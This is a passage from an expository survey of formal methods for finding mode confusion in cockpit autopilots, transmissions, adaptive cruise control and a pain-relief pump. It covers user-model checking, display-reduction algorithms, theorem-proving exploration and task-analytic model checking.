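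Rushby's *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001) gives good evidence for this from another airliner, whose autopilot could surprise pilots who reset the target altitude during a capture. Rushby tried one mental model based on common situations and another based on the training manual, and each led to surprises that the other did not. He then showed that no model based on the displayed information could work, because the autopilot's behaviour depended on a stored altitude that it did not display.

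The MD-88 is one of Rushby's less convincing examples of an autopilot whose behaviour depends on changes the pilot cannot see, because by his own account the annunciator showed ALT CAP and the ARM window went blank. A pilot's mental model could therefore be accurate if it included the rule that selecting another pitch mode during ALT CAP cancels the capture. The case for a requirements fault depends on whether pilots can reasonably be expected to remember that exception and apply it at the moment the mode changes.

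Analysts also need a way to choose a plausible mental model without already knowing which surprise they are looking for. Rushby's proposal draws on Denis Javaux, who suggested that training gives operators a fairly detailed mental model, which they then simplify with experience by forgetting transitions that rarely happen and merging similar rules into one. Bredereke and Lankenau treat Lankenau's belief about the wheels as an example of this merging.

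Designers would start with a detailed model, perhaps from the manual, and check it against the automation. They would then simplify the model in the two ways Javaux describes and check it again. If either check failed, they would change the design and repeat the process. The aim is a design simple enough that even a simplified mental model predicts its behaviour correctly. Rushby imagined a program that would do the simplifying, but in 2001 this was still a proposal. Without such a program, two analysts could simplify the same manual differently and get different results.

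An analyst could also replace the mental model with the operator's manual, written as a state machine, and check it against the real system. This would show whether a pilot who had learned the manual perfectly could still be surprised. For pilots moving from one aircraft to another, the analyst could instead check a model of the old aircraft against the new one and use the differences to plan their training.

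Rushby concedes that mental models may not be state machines. Some experiments suggest that people remember chains of actions for reaching particular goals, though those who understand a system well may think more in terms of its states. If so, a state machine might represent an experienced captain's mental model better than that of someone new to the aircraft. The method also cannot detect problems caused by heavy demands on an operator's attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model.

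## Testing whether the display tells the operator enough

An analyst can examine the information an operator receives without knowing what the operator believes. In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann take the machine and the operator's task as given and ask whether the display and manual are sufficient for that task. If they are not, even an attentive operator with a perfect memory can make mistakes. Rushby needed a plausible mental model to search the MD-88 autopilot, but Degani and Heymann take the model from the manual.

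### What the analyst has to describe

The method needs four descriptions, which Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, define formally.

The machine model is a state machine of the system's actual behaviour. It includes transitions that the user triggers and transitions that happen automatically.

The task specification divides the machine's states into groups called specification classes. The user must always know which class the machine is in and which it is about to enter, but needs to tell apart states within a class only when that is necessary to know the next class. For a pilot changing altitude, one class might contain every state from which the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude, and another every state from which it will not.

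The interface consists of the controls and the display. In the analysis, it is a list of the events the user can trigger or see. A display may show an event individually, show only that one of a group of events has happened, or not show it at all.

The user model comes from the manual and training. It is simpler than the machine model and refers only to events that appear in the interface.

The same machine may need different displays for different tasks. Degani and Heymann imagine a machine in which a single command can lead to the same final state by two routes. An operator who only has to reach that state can ignore the route. But if one route does something dangerous on the way, such as deploying the thrust reversers in flight, the operator needs to see the condition that determines which route the machine takes.

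### Running the machine and the user model together

To test an interface, the analyst combines the two models into one state machine. Each of its states is a pair (q, p), where q is the state of the machine and p is the state of the user model. Both start in their initial states, and each event then moves the pair in one of these ways:

- If the display shows the event, both change: (q, p) → (q′, p′).
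- If the display shows only that one of a group of events has happened, both change, but the user model reacts in the same way to every event in the group.
- If the display does not show the event, only the machine changes: (q, p) → (q′, p).

A program can search the reachable pairs for three faults. One is an error state, in which the machine is in one specification class and the user model is in another, so a user who followed the manual perfectly would be wrong about the mode.

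In a restricting state, the machine can do something that the user model leaves out. The user of the wheelchair Rolland had a mental model with this fault, because he wrongly believed that he could not steer while stationary.

In an augmenting state, the user model includes an action that the machine will not carry out. A manual that told 737 pilots to cancel approach mode by pressing the approach mode button again would create such a state.

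In their report, Heymann and Degani test for error states and for "blocking" states, in which the machine makes a visible transition that the user model does not include. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, also rule out augmenting states by requiring the commands in the user model to be exactly those the machine accepts at that moment.

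Combéfis and Pecheur are more lenient about automatic events. The user model must include every automatic event that can happen, but it may also include some that never do. They reason that the user does not control these events, and that an event that never happens is like one with an endless delay. However, a pilot waiting for a level-off that never comes is expecting just such an event. To catch that problem, the analyst also has to check for error states. Combéfis and Pecheur do this with a separate test of whether the user always knows the mode.

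### Resetting the altitude during a capture

Degani and Heymann's main example is the autopilot of a modern airliner. An aircraft at 5,000 feet starts to climb in vertical speed mode towards a selected altitude of 9,000. At 7,000 feet, the autopilot automatically changes to capture mode and begins to slow the climb. At 8,500 feet, the controller tells the crew to descend, and the pilot turns the altitude knob to the new value.

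If the new value is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If it is 6,000 feet, the autopilot does not fly to it, and the aircraft keeps climbing at its current vertical speed with no altitude at which it will level off. Pilots call this "killing the capture". The crew in the MD-88 incident killed a capture by selecting another pitch mode, but here the pilot has only turned a knob to a lower altitude, the same action that makes the aircraft descend when the value is 8,000 feet.

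The autopilot compares the new setting with 7,000 feet, the altitude at which the capture began. It accepts the 8,000-foot setting because it is higher, but drops the capture if the new setting is 6,000 feet.

This starting altitude differs from climb to climb. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, give the condition that triggers a capture. For a climb, it amounts to

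h = v² / 2a

where h is the distance left to the selected altitude, v is the rate of climb and a is the vertical acceleration used to level off. With the same acceleration, an aircraft climbing twice as fast begins its capture four times as far below the target.

Degani and colleagues used the manufacturer's training manuals as the user model. According to the manuals, resetting the altitude during a capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft will not capture an altitude that it is flying away from. A pilot who relied on the manuals would expect any setting below 8,500 feet to cancel the capture.

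| New setting at 8,500 feet | Prediction from the manuals | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 feet | Climbs without levelling off | Descends and levels off at 8,000 |
| 6,000 feet | Climbs without levelling off | Climbs without levelling off |

For the 8,000-foot setting, the combined machine reaches an error state. The user model is in the class of states where the aircraft will not level off, while the autopilot is in the class where it will.

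Correcting the manual to tell pilots to compare the new setting with the altitude at which the capture began would not be enough, because they would have no reliable way to find that altitude. No display shows it in advance or keeps it afterwards. A pilot could read it only by watching for the automatic mode change and looking at the altimeter at that instant. In the corrected user model, one action would therefore have two possible results, and the display would not show which to expect.

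A pilot who knew that either result was possible would still fail this test, because the task is to know whether the aircraft will level off.

Degani and Heymann conclude that either the display or the autopilot has to change. The display could show the altitude at which the capture began, but the pilot would still have to compare it with the new setting. An indication of whether the aircraft will level off would make that comparison unnecessary.

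Training could still do more than this argument suggests. Pilots do not always need to know the exact altitude at which the capture began, because any setting below the altitude where they started the climb must also be below that point. They might also avoid the problem by always selecting the autopilot's "Change Level" mode after resetting the altitude during a capture. According to Degani and colleagues, this mode will capture a new altitude whether it is ahead of the aircraft or behind it. Pilots would then not need to predict what the autopilot would otherwise have done, but they would have to remember the procedure, often just after an unexpected instruction from the controller.

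#### An incident with the same autopilot

A report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System describes a crew climbing to 27,000 feet. At 26,500 feet, with the autopilot in capture mode, the controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. There was no altitude warning, and neither pilot noticed the slow climb. At 28,500 feet, the controller asked for their altitude, and the captain began an immediate descent.

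The incident shows that cancelling a capture can surprise a real crew, but it is weaker evidence that the altitude missing from the display caused the surprise. The new setting was far below the aircraft, and the manuals' simple rule correctly predicted that the aircraft would climb away from it, so a crew who remembered the rule could have expected the climb. Degani and Heymann state that the dependence on the start of the capture is "practically unknown" to pilots, but they do not report a survey. Crews who had often seen the autopilot accept a lower altitude might well have concluded that it always would.

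Degani and Heymann say that after such surprises, some pilots blame themselves for not paying attention. Others report a malfunction and ask a mechanic to fix the autopilot, which always checks out as working. A mechanic can test only whether the equipment works as designed, so the inspection cannot reveal that the display lacks something the pilot needs.

Comparing the whole user model with the autopilot revealed a second ambiguity, in altitude hold mode, where turning the vertical speed wheel could have more than one result. Degani and colleagues found another possible surprise that did not come from an error in the manual. A pilot climbing in Change Level mode can reset the altitude and be sure that the aircraft will capture it. But once the autopilot has switched itself to capture mode, the same reset sends it to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft may not level off.

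### A transmission with three modes

Heymann and Degani describe a simplified vehicle transmission that is small enough to show the whole method. It has eight internal states: three in low (L1, L2 and L3), two in medium (M1 and M2) and three in high (H1, H2 and H3). The driver moves a lever up or down to change between low, medium and high. Within each mode, the transmission shifts between internal states automatically.

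The driver's task is to know whether the transmission is in low, medium or high mode and which mode it will enter next, so these three modes are the specification classes. The driver does not need to distinguish H1 from H2 unless the difference affects a later change of mode.

The natural display has one label for each of the three modes. With it, the operator can always predict the result of moving the lever down, or of moving it up from medium. But in low, the result of moving it up depends on the internal state. From L1 or L2 the transmission goes to M1, but from L3 it skips medium and goes to H1.

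Suppose the vehicle starts in L1 and shifts up automatically twice. The machine is now in L3, and the display still reads "low". When the driver moves the lever up, the machine enters H1. The user model allows either medium or high, so the combined machine includes the pair (H1, medium). This pair is an error state because the driver expects medium but the vehicle is in high.

Heymann and Degani then try to supply the missing information with a display that splits low into "low 1" and "low 2". Moving the lever up should lead to medium from "low 1" and to high from "low 2". An automatic up-shift moves the display from "low 1" to "low 2". This display fails after a single automatic up-shift, when the machine is in L2 and the user model is in "low 2". Moving the lever up then takes the machine to M1 and the user model to high, which is another error state.

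A designer could keep inventing and testing displays but might never find a correct one, and could not be sure that a correct display was the simplest.

### Finding the smallest correct display

Heymann and Degani's reduction algorithm starts from the full machine and merges compatible states, meaning states that the user need not tell apart. Two states are compatible if they belong to the same specification class and no sequence of events possible from both can lead to different classes. The algorithm finds the pairs that break this rule and treats the rest as compatible.

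The eight states of the transmission form 28 pairs. In 21 of these, the two states are in different modes, so the algorithm immediately marks them as incompatible. For each of the remaining seven pairs, it checks where the same event would take the two states.

| Pair | An event that leads to different states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | Lever up: M1 or H1 | Incompatible |
| L2 and L3 | Lever up: M1 or H1 | Incompatible |
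| L1 and L2 | Automatic up-shift: L2 or L3 | Incompatible, because L2 and L3 are |
| M1 and M2 | Lever up: H1 or H2 | Compatible |
| H1 and H2 | Automatic up-shift: H2 or H3 | Compatible |
| H2 and H3 | Automatic down-shift: H1 or H2 | Compatible |
| H1 and H3 | None | Compatible |

The algorithm needs more than one pass because whether one pair of states is compatible can depend on whether another pair is. L1 and L2 look compatible at first because moving the lever up from either leads to M1. But after one automatic up-shift they become L2 and L3, from which the same lever movement leads to different modes, so L1 and L2 are incompatible too. The algorithm repeats the check until a pass finds no new incompatible pairs, then treats the remaining pairs as compatible.

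The algorithm then builds the largest possible groups of states in which every pair is compatible. For the transmission, these are {L1}, {L2}, {L3}, {M1, M2} and {H1, H2, H3}. In general, the algorithm looks for a selection of these groups that covers every state, but would leave some state uncovered if any group were removed. Only one selection is possible here, and each group in it becomes a state of the new user model. The model's transitions are derived from the machine's. For example, both medium states go to high when the driver moves the lever up, so the merged medium state does too.

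The last step is to simplify the events. The display can leave out an event that never changes the state of the reduced model and combine events that always have the same effect. Neither simplification works for the transmission, because automatic shifts change the state within low, and shifting up and shifting down have different effects. The smallest correct user model therefore has five states, and the display must distinguish three versions of low. When Heymann and Degani combined this model with the machine, they found no error or blocking states.

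Combéfis and Pecheur reached the same five-state model with a different algorithm, which starts with large groups of states and splits them. States that accept the same commands begin in the same group, so the transmission's states start in low, medium and high groups. The lever then separates L3 from the other two low states, and the automatic up-shift separates L1 from L2. The agreement is good evidence that both algorithms work correctly on this example. No drivers took part, so it provides little evidence about whether drivers would find five states easy to follow.

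The result also depends on how the analyst labels events. Heymann and Degani gave every automatic up-shift the same label, so a driver relying on those events has to count them. A light that came on only in L3 would be simpler. The driver could look at it before moving the lever and predict the lever's effect, even without knowing whether an unlit light meant L1 or L2. The display would need only four modes. The driver could not predict whether the next automatic shift would turn the light on, but would not need to. The algorithm could find this solution only if the analyst gave the shift into L3 its own label.

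Combéfis and Pecheur point out that the information can come from sources other than a display. A driver might follow the automatic shifts by listening to the engine, which would satisfy the formal test as long as the driver heard every shift.

### Larger machines

In another of Heymann and Degani's examples, the algorithm reduced an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to a user model with five states and 16 transitions. The groups of machine states overlapped, so the same state could appear to the user under two labels, depending on how the machine had reached it. Heymann and Degani concede that the results are not always intuitive. Some machines have several reduced models that the algorithm cannot shrink further, and the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

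Combéfis and Pecheur tried their algorithm on a model of an air conditioner, based on its user manual. It reduced the model's 154 states to a user model with 27. Users could ignore the fan speed, but they had to know the current temperature setting because the "up" and "down" buttons were not available at every setting. If the model instead treated the buttons as always available but sometimes without effect, users would no longer need to know the setting, and the user model would be smaller. A person pressing the buttons would hardly notice the difference, so a smaller user model does not always mean a machine that is easier to use.

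Aircraft systems are much larger. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, worked with a partial model of the Boeing 777's autopilot. It had too many states for their algorithms to handle at once, so they analysed it in parts. The smallest user model for one part with 7,680 states had 25 states.

They also found a potential mode confusion in the airspeed logic. The algorithm could not produce a suitable user model and instead gave a sequence of events that showed why. The researchers then traced the problem to the tables that defined the logic. This shows that the method can find problems in a design with thousands of states before anyone has built a display for it. It does not establish that the real aircraft has the same fault, because the researchers studied a model built in a prototyping tool.

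### What the method assumes and leaves out

The method assumes a deterministic machine, in which an event in a given internal state always has the same result. Otherwise, even a user who knew the machine completely could not predict its behaviour. Combéfis and Pecheur relax this condition slightly by allowing uncertain results that make no difference to what the user can control. That would still exclude many systems whose responses vary in ways that matter, including AI agents.

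Degani and colleagues also assume that the controls are adequate for the task and that the analyst can express both the task and the user model formally. They do not question the task specification, although it largely determines what counts as a fault. Their autopilot has two kinds of vertical speed climb, one that will end at the selected altitude and one that will not, and the mode annunciator shows the same label for both. If the task were only to know which label applied, both climbs would belong to the same specification class, and the analysis would find no fault when a pilot could not tell them apart. Someone has to include levelling off in the task specification before the algorithm can find a display that shows whether it will happen.

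Heymann and Degani deliberately consider which information the user needs and when, but not how a display should present it, so their test does not cover size, position, colour or prominence. The A320's panel at Strasbourg could have passed, because it displayed the active descent mode and the size of the letters would not have counted.

The user model also represents an operator with perfect memory who never misses an event. The five-state transmission model is correct for a driver who notices every automatic shift, but a driver who misses one could expect medium when the vehicle is about to enter high. Combéfis and Pecheur left imperfect memory to future work, and Combéfis and colleagues did not model a distracted operator who misses something on the display. A display that keeps showing the current state would help such an operator more than one that briefly signals each change, but this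 analysis could give both displays the same result.

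## Searching a full mode specification for hidden behaviour

Engineers at NASA and Rockwell Collins defined risky design features, such as indirect mode changes, as exact statements about a specification, and used software to find every place where the features occurred. They did not use a model of the pilot's beliefs, which Rushby's search needed, or a description of the operator's task, which Degani and Heymann's test needed.

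Butler and colleagues traced mode confusion to at least three sources: displays that show too little, automation that is needlessly complicated, and crews who misunderstand how it behaves. Human factors research had concentrated on the displays, so they examined the logic behind them. Their example was a version of Miller and Potts's flight guidance system, a simplified composite of several real ones. They connected a running model to a mock-up cockpit so pilots could press buttons and watch the modes change on a diagram. They also translated the model by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover from SRI International.

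### Trying to prove something false

A theorem prover applies rules of logic to a description to prove statements about it. If a proof gets stuck, the theorem prover PVS displays the remaining cases. Butler and colleagues used this feature by trying to prove a claim they expected to be false, that no mode ever changes without crew input.

One of the remaining cases was the indirect mode change that turns the flight director on when the aircraft exceeds its speed limit. To find it, the analysts only had to define which events were crew inputs and what counted as a mode change.

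Miller and Potts found their seven ignored commands in the same way. They tried to prove that every crew input causes a mode change, and the failed proof led them to the exceptions. They then added the exceptions to the claim, so that rerunning the proof after a change to the model would expose any new ones.

A proof like this covers every state without checking each one individually. Miller and Potts first established some basic rules, for example that exactly one lateral mode is active whenever the flight director is on. The rules hold when the system starts, and no event can move the system from a state that obeys them to one that breaks them. Every reachable state therefore obeys the rules, and Miller and Potts could use PVS to reason about all of those states together.

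However, the results apply only to the model. Turning the wheel in vertical speed mode should also have been on the list of ignored commands, because it changes the target rate but not the mode. It was missing because the unfinished model wrongly switched to pitch mode when the wheel turned.

Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, rebuilt the same mode logic in three model checkers, including Murphi, which Rushby had used. The logic had 242 states and 14 possible events, and Murphi explored all 3,388 combinations in under two seconds. They also found that the exceptions in the PVS version were too broad, covering some situations that were not sources of mode confusion. The PVS proof could not have revealed this, because an overly broad exception only makes the amended claim easier to prove.

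### Twenty-one ways into Roll mode

Joshi and colleagues worked with a much larger specification. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) describes it as about 160 pages long, with 41 inputs and 16 small state machines. It was similar in size and complexity to a real product but did not describe one. Software from the University of Minnesota translated it automatically for PVS and the model checker NuSMV. Miller and colleagues had to simplify it slightly because numerical inputs such as altitude created too many states for NuSMV to search. They replaced comparisons between altitudes with true-or-false inputs.

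Miller and colleagues first used the tools for verification, which means checking statements the analyst already believes are true. They turned 281 written requirements into formal statements, and NuSMV could check them all in less than an hour. One requirement was that pressing the heading button should select heading mode. NuSMV showed that this could fail if another event arrived at the same moment, or if the pilot's side of the system was only acting as a backup, so they added both exceptions to the requirement.

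To look for mode confusion, Joshi and colleagues mostly used what they call exploration. The analyst starts with a statement that is probably false and uses the tool to find out why. To find every way of entering a mode, the procedure is:

1. Claim that the system never enters the mode.
2. Run the tool, which finds a counterexample.
3. Add the counterexample to the claim as a known exception.
4. Repeat until the tool proves that there are no other ways in.

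Pilots and engineers can then review the finished list for anything likely to confuse a crew.

Joshi and colleagues applied this to "off-normal" modes, because Sarter and Woods had found that pilots had the most difficulty with modes in unusual situations. A committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists chose the modes. They included Roll, although it is the default lateral mode, because pilots never select it directly. It becomes active when another lateral mode ends, so there are many ways into it.

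The researchers already knew of 19 ways to enter Roll, so they started with those instead of an empty list. They first checked that each one led to Roll, which often revealed exceptions. For example, they had thought that the system would enter Roll if a pilot pressed the flight level change button while the mode labels were off. The tools showed that it would enter heading mode instead if the pilot pressed the heading button at the same time. This check guards against the overly broad exceptions that Lüttgen and Carreno had found in the earlier work.

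Joshi and colleagues then tried to prove that the system could not enter Roll in any other way. The proof failed, and from the failure they found two more ways. The proof succeeded once they had added these to the list, for a total of 21.

None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, and the study did not test whether any of them would confuse a pilot. But people who knew the specification well could not produce a complete list, and anyone writing a pilot's manual from it would probably have the same difficulty.

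The two tools suited different parts of the work. NuSMV runs automatically but gives one counterexample at a time. Several counterexamples may have the same cause, which the analyst has to recognise and express as a single condition. PVS presents all the unresolved cases together, but Miller and colleagues report that some proofs took hours or days to construct. The completed proofs usually ran in under 20 seconds.

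Simultaneous inputs caused a class of errors, some of which put the model into an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues therefore ranked the inputs and made the system act on the one with the highest priority. They made exceptions for a few events the system should not miss, such as picking up a navigation signal, and for inputs that did not interfere with each other. But a pilot's button press could still have no effect if it coincided with a higher-priority input.

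### What the flight director switch changes

The same approach can show everything a single button does. The analyst states what pressing it should change, tries to prove it changes nothing else, and adds each exception to the description. This divides a long specification into short rules, one for each combination of a button and a part of the system.

For the flight director switch, Joshi and colleagues first claimed that pressing it never affects the autopilot. PVS confirmed this within seconds. The effect on the mode labels was more complicated, and they needed several attempts to describe it correctly:

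- If the labels are off, pressing the switch turns them on.
- If the labels are on, they stay on if the pilot's own flight director was off before the press, the other pilot's flight director is on, the autopilot is engaged or the aircraft is flying too fast.
- Otherwise, the labels go off.

The switch's main purpose is to turn the steering guidance on or off, so these effects on the labels are side effects. To look for a hidden mode, Joshi and colleagues asked whether a pilot could find out everything the rule depends on.

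| What the pilot needs to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Whether the mode labels are on | Pilot's main display |
| Whether the pilot's own flight director is on | Pilot's main display |
| Whether the autopilot is engaged | Pilot's main display |
| Whether the aircraft is flying too fast | Visual and audible alarms |
| Whether the other pilot's flight director is on | The other pilot's display |

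The last row is the hidden mode. The test is strict in assuming that a pilot may not see the other display, but lenient in assuming that the pilot remembers what was on the main display just before the press and knows the whole rule.

Miller and colleagues also checked whether the system ever ignored the switch. They tried to prove that pressing it always turns the pilot's steering guidance on or off, unless a higher-priority event occurs at the same time. The proof failed because pressing the switch has no effect when the aircraft is flying too fast with the guidance already on. After they added this exception, PVS proved the claim in under ten seconds.

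In Miller and Potts's earlier system, pressing the switch at excessive speed removed the guidance but left the mode labels. This reduced clutter and showed the pilot that the system had registered the press. Under the later specification, the press produced no such response.

### Comparing the displays of any two states

To check that no two combinations of modes produce the same display, Joshi and colleagues set out to prove a theorem about any two states of the system, s1 and s2. Leaving out a condition about which side of the system is active, it reads:

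`NOT same_modes(s1, s2) IMPLIES NOT same_annunciations(s1, s2)`

In other words, if the modes differ, the annunciations must differ too. NuSMV could not check this with the temporal logic CTL. A CTL formula describes what can happen as a system moves from state to state, for example that a condition must hold after every possible next step. But the theorem compares two arbitrary states, and the system might never move from one to the other. PVS uses a more expressive logic in which s1 and s2 can stand for any states.

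Joshi and colleagues proved a smaller statement for each mode and combined these statements to prove the theorem. The statement for Roll needed two parts of the display, because the signal for an active Roll mode is off both when Roll is inactive and when all the labels are off.

The theorem was true of the specification even though the flight director switch had a hidden mode. The definition of "same modes" included the pilot's own flight director but not the other pilot's, so the theorem did not cover the missing information. The theorem also required only that the displays differ, even slightly. Miller and Potts's earlier system, in which only the lights around the buttons distinguished two armed modes, would pass or fail depending on whether the analyst counted the lights as annunciations.

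### The standard for adaptive cruise control

A model checker can compare any two states of a system if the analyst gives it two copies of that system. The computer scientists Alyssa Byrnes and Cynthia Sturton used this technique on ISO 15622:2018, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or at a set distance from the car in front, whichever requires the lower speed.

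*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reported 23 transitions that violated determinism, meaning that the same inputs in the same state could lead to different modes. Byrnes and Sturton traced these violations to three major ambiguities in the standard. Another search found 52 transitions that violated at least one property about what the system communicates to the driver.

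The standard does not specify whether the system should go to "speed control" or "following" when it leaves standby, so manufacturers can choose. Any particular car may still be predictable, but a driver who learns exactly what it does might be surprised by another car that meets the same standard.

Byrnes and Sturton give a fuller account in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, where they wrote one property for each of four design flaws. The first three properties in the table below become progressively stricter because they require the driver to be able to predict the next mode from less and less information. Byrnes and Sturton counted each violation only once.

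| Property | Requirement | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The current mode, all inputs and all internal variables determine the next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The current mode, all inputs and the car's speed determine the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The current mode and the driver's input determine the next mode | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without an input from the driver | 24 | 18 |

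The total was 116, with 46 violations of determinism instead of 23. Both analyses used the 2018 edition of the standard, so the increase must have come from how the researchers modelled the standard or counted the violations. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how confusing the standard is. The seven ambiguities behind them are more useful, because a revision of the standard could address each one.

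One ambiguity concerns simultaneous inputs, which had also caused trouble in the flight guidance specification. If the driver presses "cancel" just as the car in front slows down, the standard does not specify whether the system should go to standby or start following that car. Byrnes and Sturton proposed giving system errors the highest priority, then the driver's inputs, then everything else. They suggested clarifying the standard to resolve this and three other ambiguities, and leaving the remaining three to the designers of the driver's display.

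Byrnes and Sturton also automated exploration with a script that added each violation to the property as an exception and reran the checker until it found no more. Joshi and colleagues had needed a person to guide the proofs.

### Deciding which findings matter

Byrnes and Sturton (2019) noted that some ambiguity is useful because a system that reported everything would overload the driver. They asked, "Which ambiguities do we care about?" and later tried to answer this with a second search. They modelled a driver who acts on a mistaken belief about the mode, then realises the mistake and corrects it after 1.5 seconds. The driver was either going straight or changing lanes, while the cars in front and behind sped up or slowed down. They classed a confusion as dangerous if it led to a crash that a driver who knew the mode would have avoided from the same starting conditions.

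This reduced the list from 116 violations to 62. The result depends heavily on the scenarios, in which the cars started only 4.5 metres apart and could be travelling at up to 40 metres per second. At that speed, a car covers the gap in about a ninth of a second. Drivers do not normally follow that closely, so some of the 62 may be harmless in ordinary traffic. But real drivers may take longer than 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake, so some of the other 54 could be dangerous.

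*Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* described how Rockwell Collins used NuSMV to verify the mode logic of its FCS 5000 flight control system. More recent research has automated other parts of the process. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn written requirements into properties for a checker. The two language models tested struggled with ambiguous requirements. More capable models could do more of the translation, but if a standard allows two modes after standby, somebody still has to decide which one it should require.

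*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) brings back a model of the human, in a method for systems such as driver assistance, which may need to respond differently to an inattentive driver. The method looks for a strategy that will keep the system safe, given the information the controller has about the person. If there is none, the designers refine the human model or change what the automation can do. The method could help them judge whether a particular behaviour is dangerous, but the answer again depends on how well the model represents people.

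A successful proof does not show that the specification is good. One participant in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people who use formal proof in industry and research, said that after a positive result "you have to know that your specification is good".

Joshi and colleagues left that decision for the flight guidance system to pilots and human factors experts, and suggested presenting the results more intuitively to reviewers unfamiliar with mathematical logic. A proof can show that the flight director switch does nothing when the aircraft is flying too fast. The reviewers would have to decide whether keeping the guidance displayed at that moment is worth the risk that a pilot will think the switch has failed.

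## Adding the operator's tasks and the wider control loop

The searches described so far leave out the procedure an operator follows. The pilot in Rushby's MD-88 model can use any control at any moment, so a proof that the flight director switch does nothing when the aircraft is too fast does not show whether a crew would ever have reason to press it then. If the model includes the operator's task, an analyst can check whether an operator who follows the procedure can end up in danger, and which departures from it are dangerous.

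### A task as a state machine

Human factors engineers often describe a job as a tree, in which a goal breaks down into activities and each activity into single actions. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and colleagues developed a language for writing such trees so that a model checker can search them. Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, gives the example of setting the alarm on a digital clock:

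1. Press the buzzer button to enter the alarm-setting mode.
2. Press plus or minus until the display shows the right time.
3. Press the buzzer button again to leave the mode.

Each activity can have a precondition that determines when it may start, a repeat condition that determines when the person may do it again, and a completion condition that determines when it is finished. In the second step, the person may start and repeat the activity as long as the displayed time is wrong, and finishes when it is right.

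Each group of activities or actions also has an operator that sets how many of them the person must do and in what order. The three steps have the operator "ord", which requires all of them in sequence. Plus and minus have "xor", which allows exactly one per turn. Other operators let the person choose the order, overlap activities or leave some out.

At any moment, an activity is ready, executing or done. If the person does the activities in a group one at a time in any order, one of them can start only when

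(parent is executing) ∧ (no sibling is executing)

The symbol ∧ means "and", the parent is the larger activity, and the siblings are the other activities in the group. For a fixed order, the second part changes to "the previous sibling is done". The activity's own precondition must also hold. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) describes a program that applies these rules to translate a task tree into a model checker's language.

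The translated task runs alongside models of the operator's goals, the device's interface, its automation and, where relevant, the surroundings. In a model of a car with cruise control, the surroundings were a traffic light and merging traffic. The driver's tasks were to keep to a desired speed, avoid the merging traffic and respond to the light. The search found a sequence that violated a safety property even though the modelled driver carried out every task as written. A search limited to mistaken actions would miss this kind of fault.

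### Skipped and repeated actions

Bolton also developed two ways to add errors automatically, so the analyst does not have to think of each one. One draws on Erik Hollnagel's classification of errors by their outward form. It extends the task tree so that the operator can skip an action, repeat it or do a different one, up to a number of errors the analyst chooses.

The other draws on James Reason's work on slips of attention and adds transitions between ready, executing and done that the conditions would normally forbid. For example, someone who doesn't notice that the clock already shows the right time might keep pressing plus.

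Bolton tried both on a model of a pilot preparing an aircraft's landing gear, flaps and spoilers for landing. When the pilot could overlap the steps, the search found a violation without added errors. When the steps had a fixed order, the violations Bolton illustrates involve either an added error or a degraded hydraulic system for the landing gear doors. A fixed order seems to help, but only while the pilot follows it and the equipment works normally.

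These searches can show that one skipped step could cause harm, but not how often anyone would skip it, because they treat every permitted slip as equally possible.

### A pain-relief pump

Bolton and Bass applied the method to the Baxter Ipump, which lets patients give themselves pain medication within limits that a health worker sets. The worker programs the pump with eight buttons and a small screen. The pump has three dosing modes: doses on the patient's request, a continuous flow, or both.

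They checked whether a user could program a prescription correctly and whether the pump could ever allow patient-requested doses with no delay between them, which could lead to an overdose.

| Version of the model | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Representative model of pump programming | No result | No result |
| Fewer features and only four prescriptions | 5.9 hours | Ran out of memory |
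| Basic pump, user can press anything | 6 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Basic pump, user follows the procedures | 57 seconds | 10.6 hours |

Bolton and Bass, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, report that the first version of their pump model took more than 24 hours to convert into the form the checker needed, and then exhausted the computer's memory. To make the second version manageable, they removed features such as the choice of units, the security code and the alert for a pump left partly programmed. For the basic pump, they also removed the choice of dosing mode. The only versions that completed both checks left out the dosing modes, which a health worker might well confuse on the real pump.

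Most of the difficulty came from numerical values. The Rolland study could group the wheelchair's speeds into three categories, but a pump user edits a dose digit by digit, so the model had to keep the individual values. Even the basic pump allowed 99 doses and five delays, which combine into 495 prescriptions.

The procedures made the second check take nearly 300 times as long, even though they ruled out so many button presses that the number of states fell by 98%, from about 79 billion to 1.5 billion. The checker was symbolic, meaning that it handled large sets of states together, so the number of states was a poor guide to the work involved. In a separate benchmark, the checker took 21 seconds on a task with 24 potentially overlapping actions and 565 billion states.

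Neither pump check revealed a problem with how people use the device. When Bolton later added attention slips to a pump operator's task, the search found a violation. The study gives good evidence that analysts can combine procedures and device in one search, but the modeled device had to be much simpler than the one in the hospital.

### Tracing an unsafe action back to a belief

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids the problem of too many states because analysts use diagrams and questions instead of an exhaustive search. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents it as a hazard analysis based on the view that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between working components as well as from component failures. The tiltrotor study mentioned earlier used STPA.

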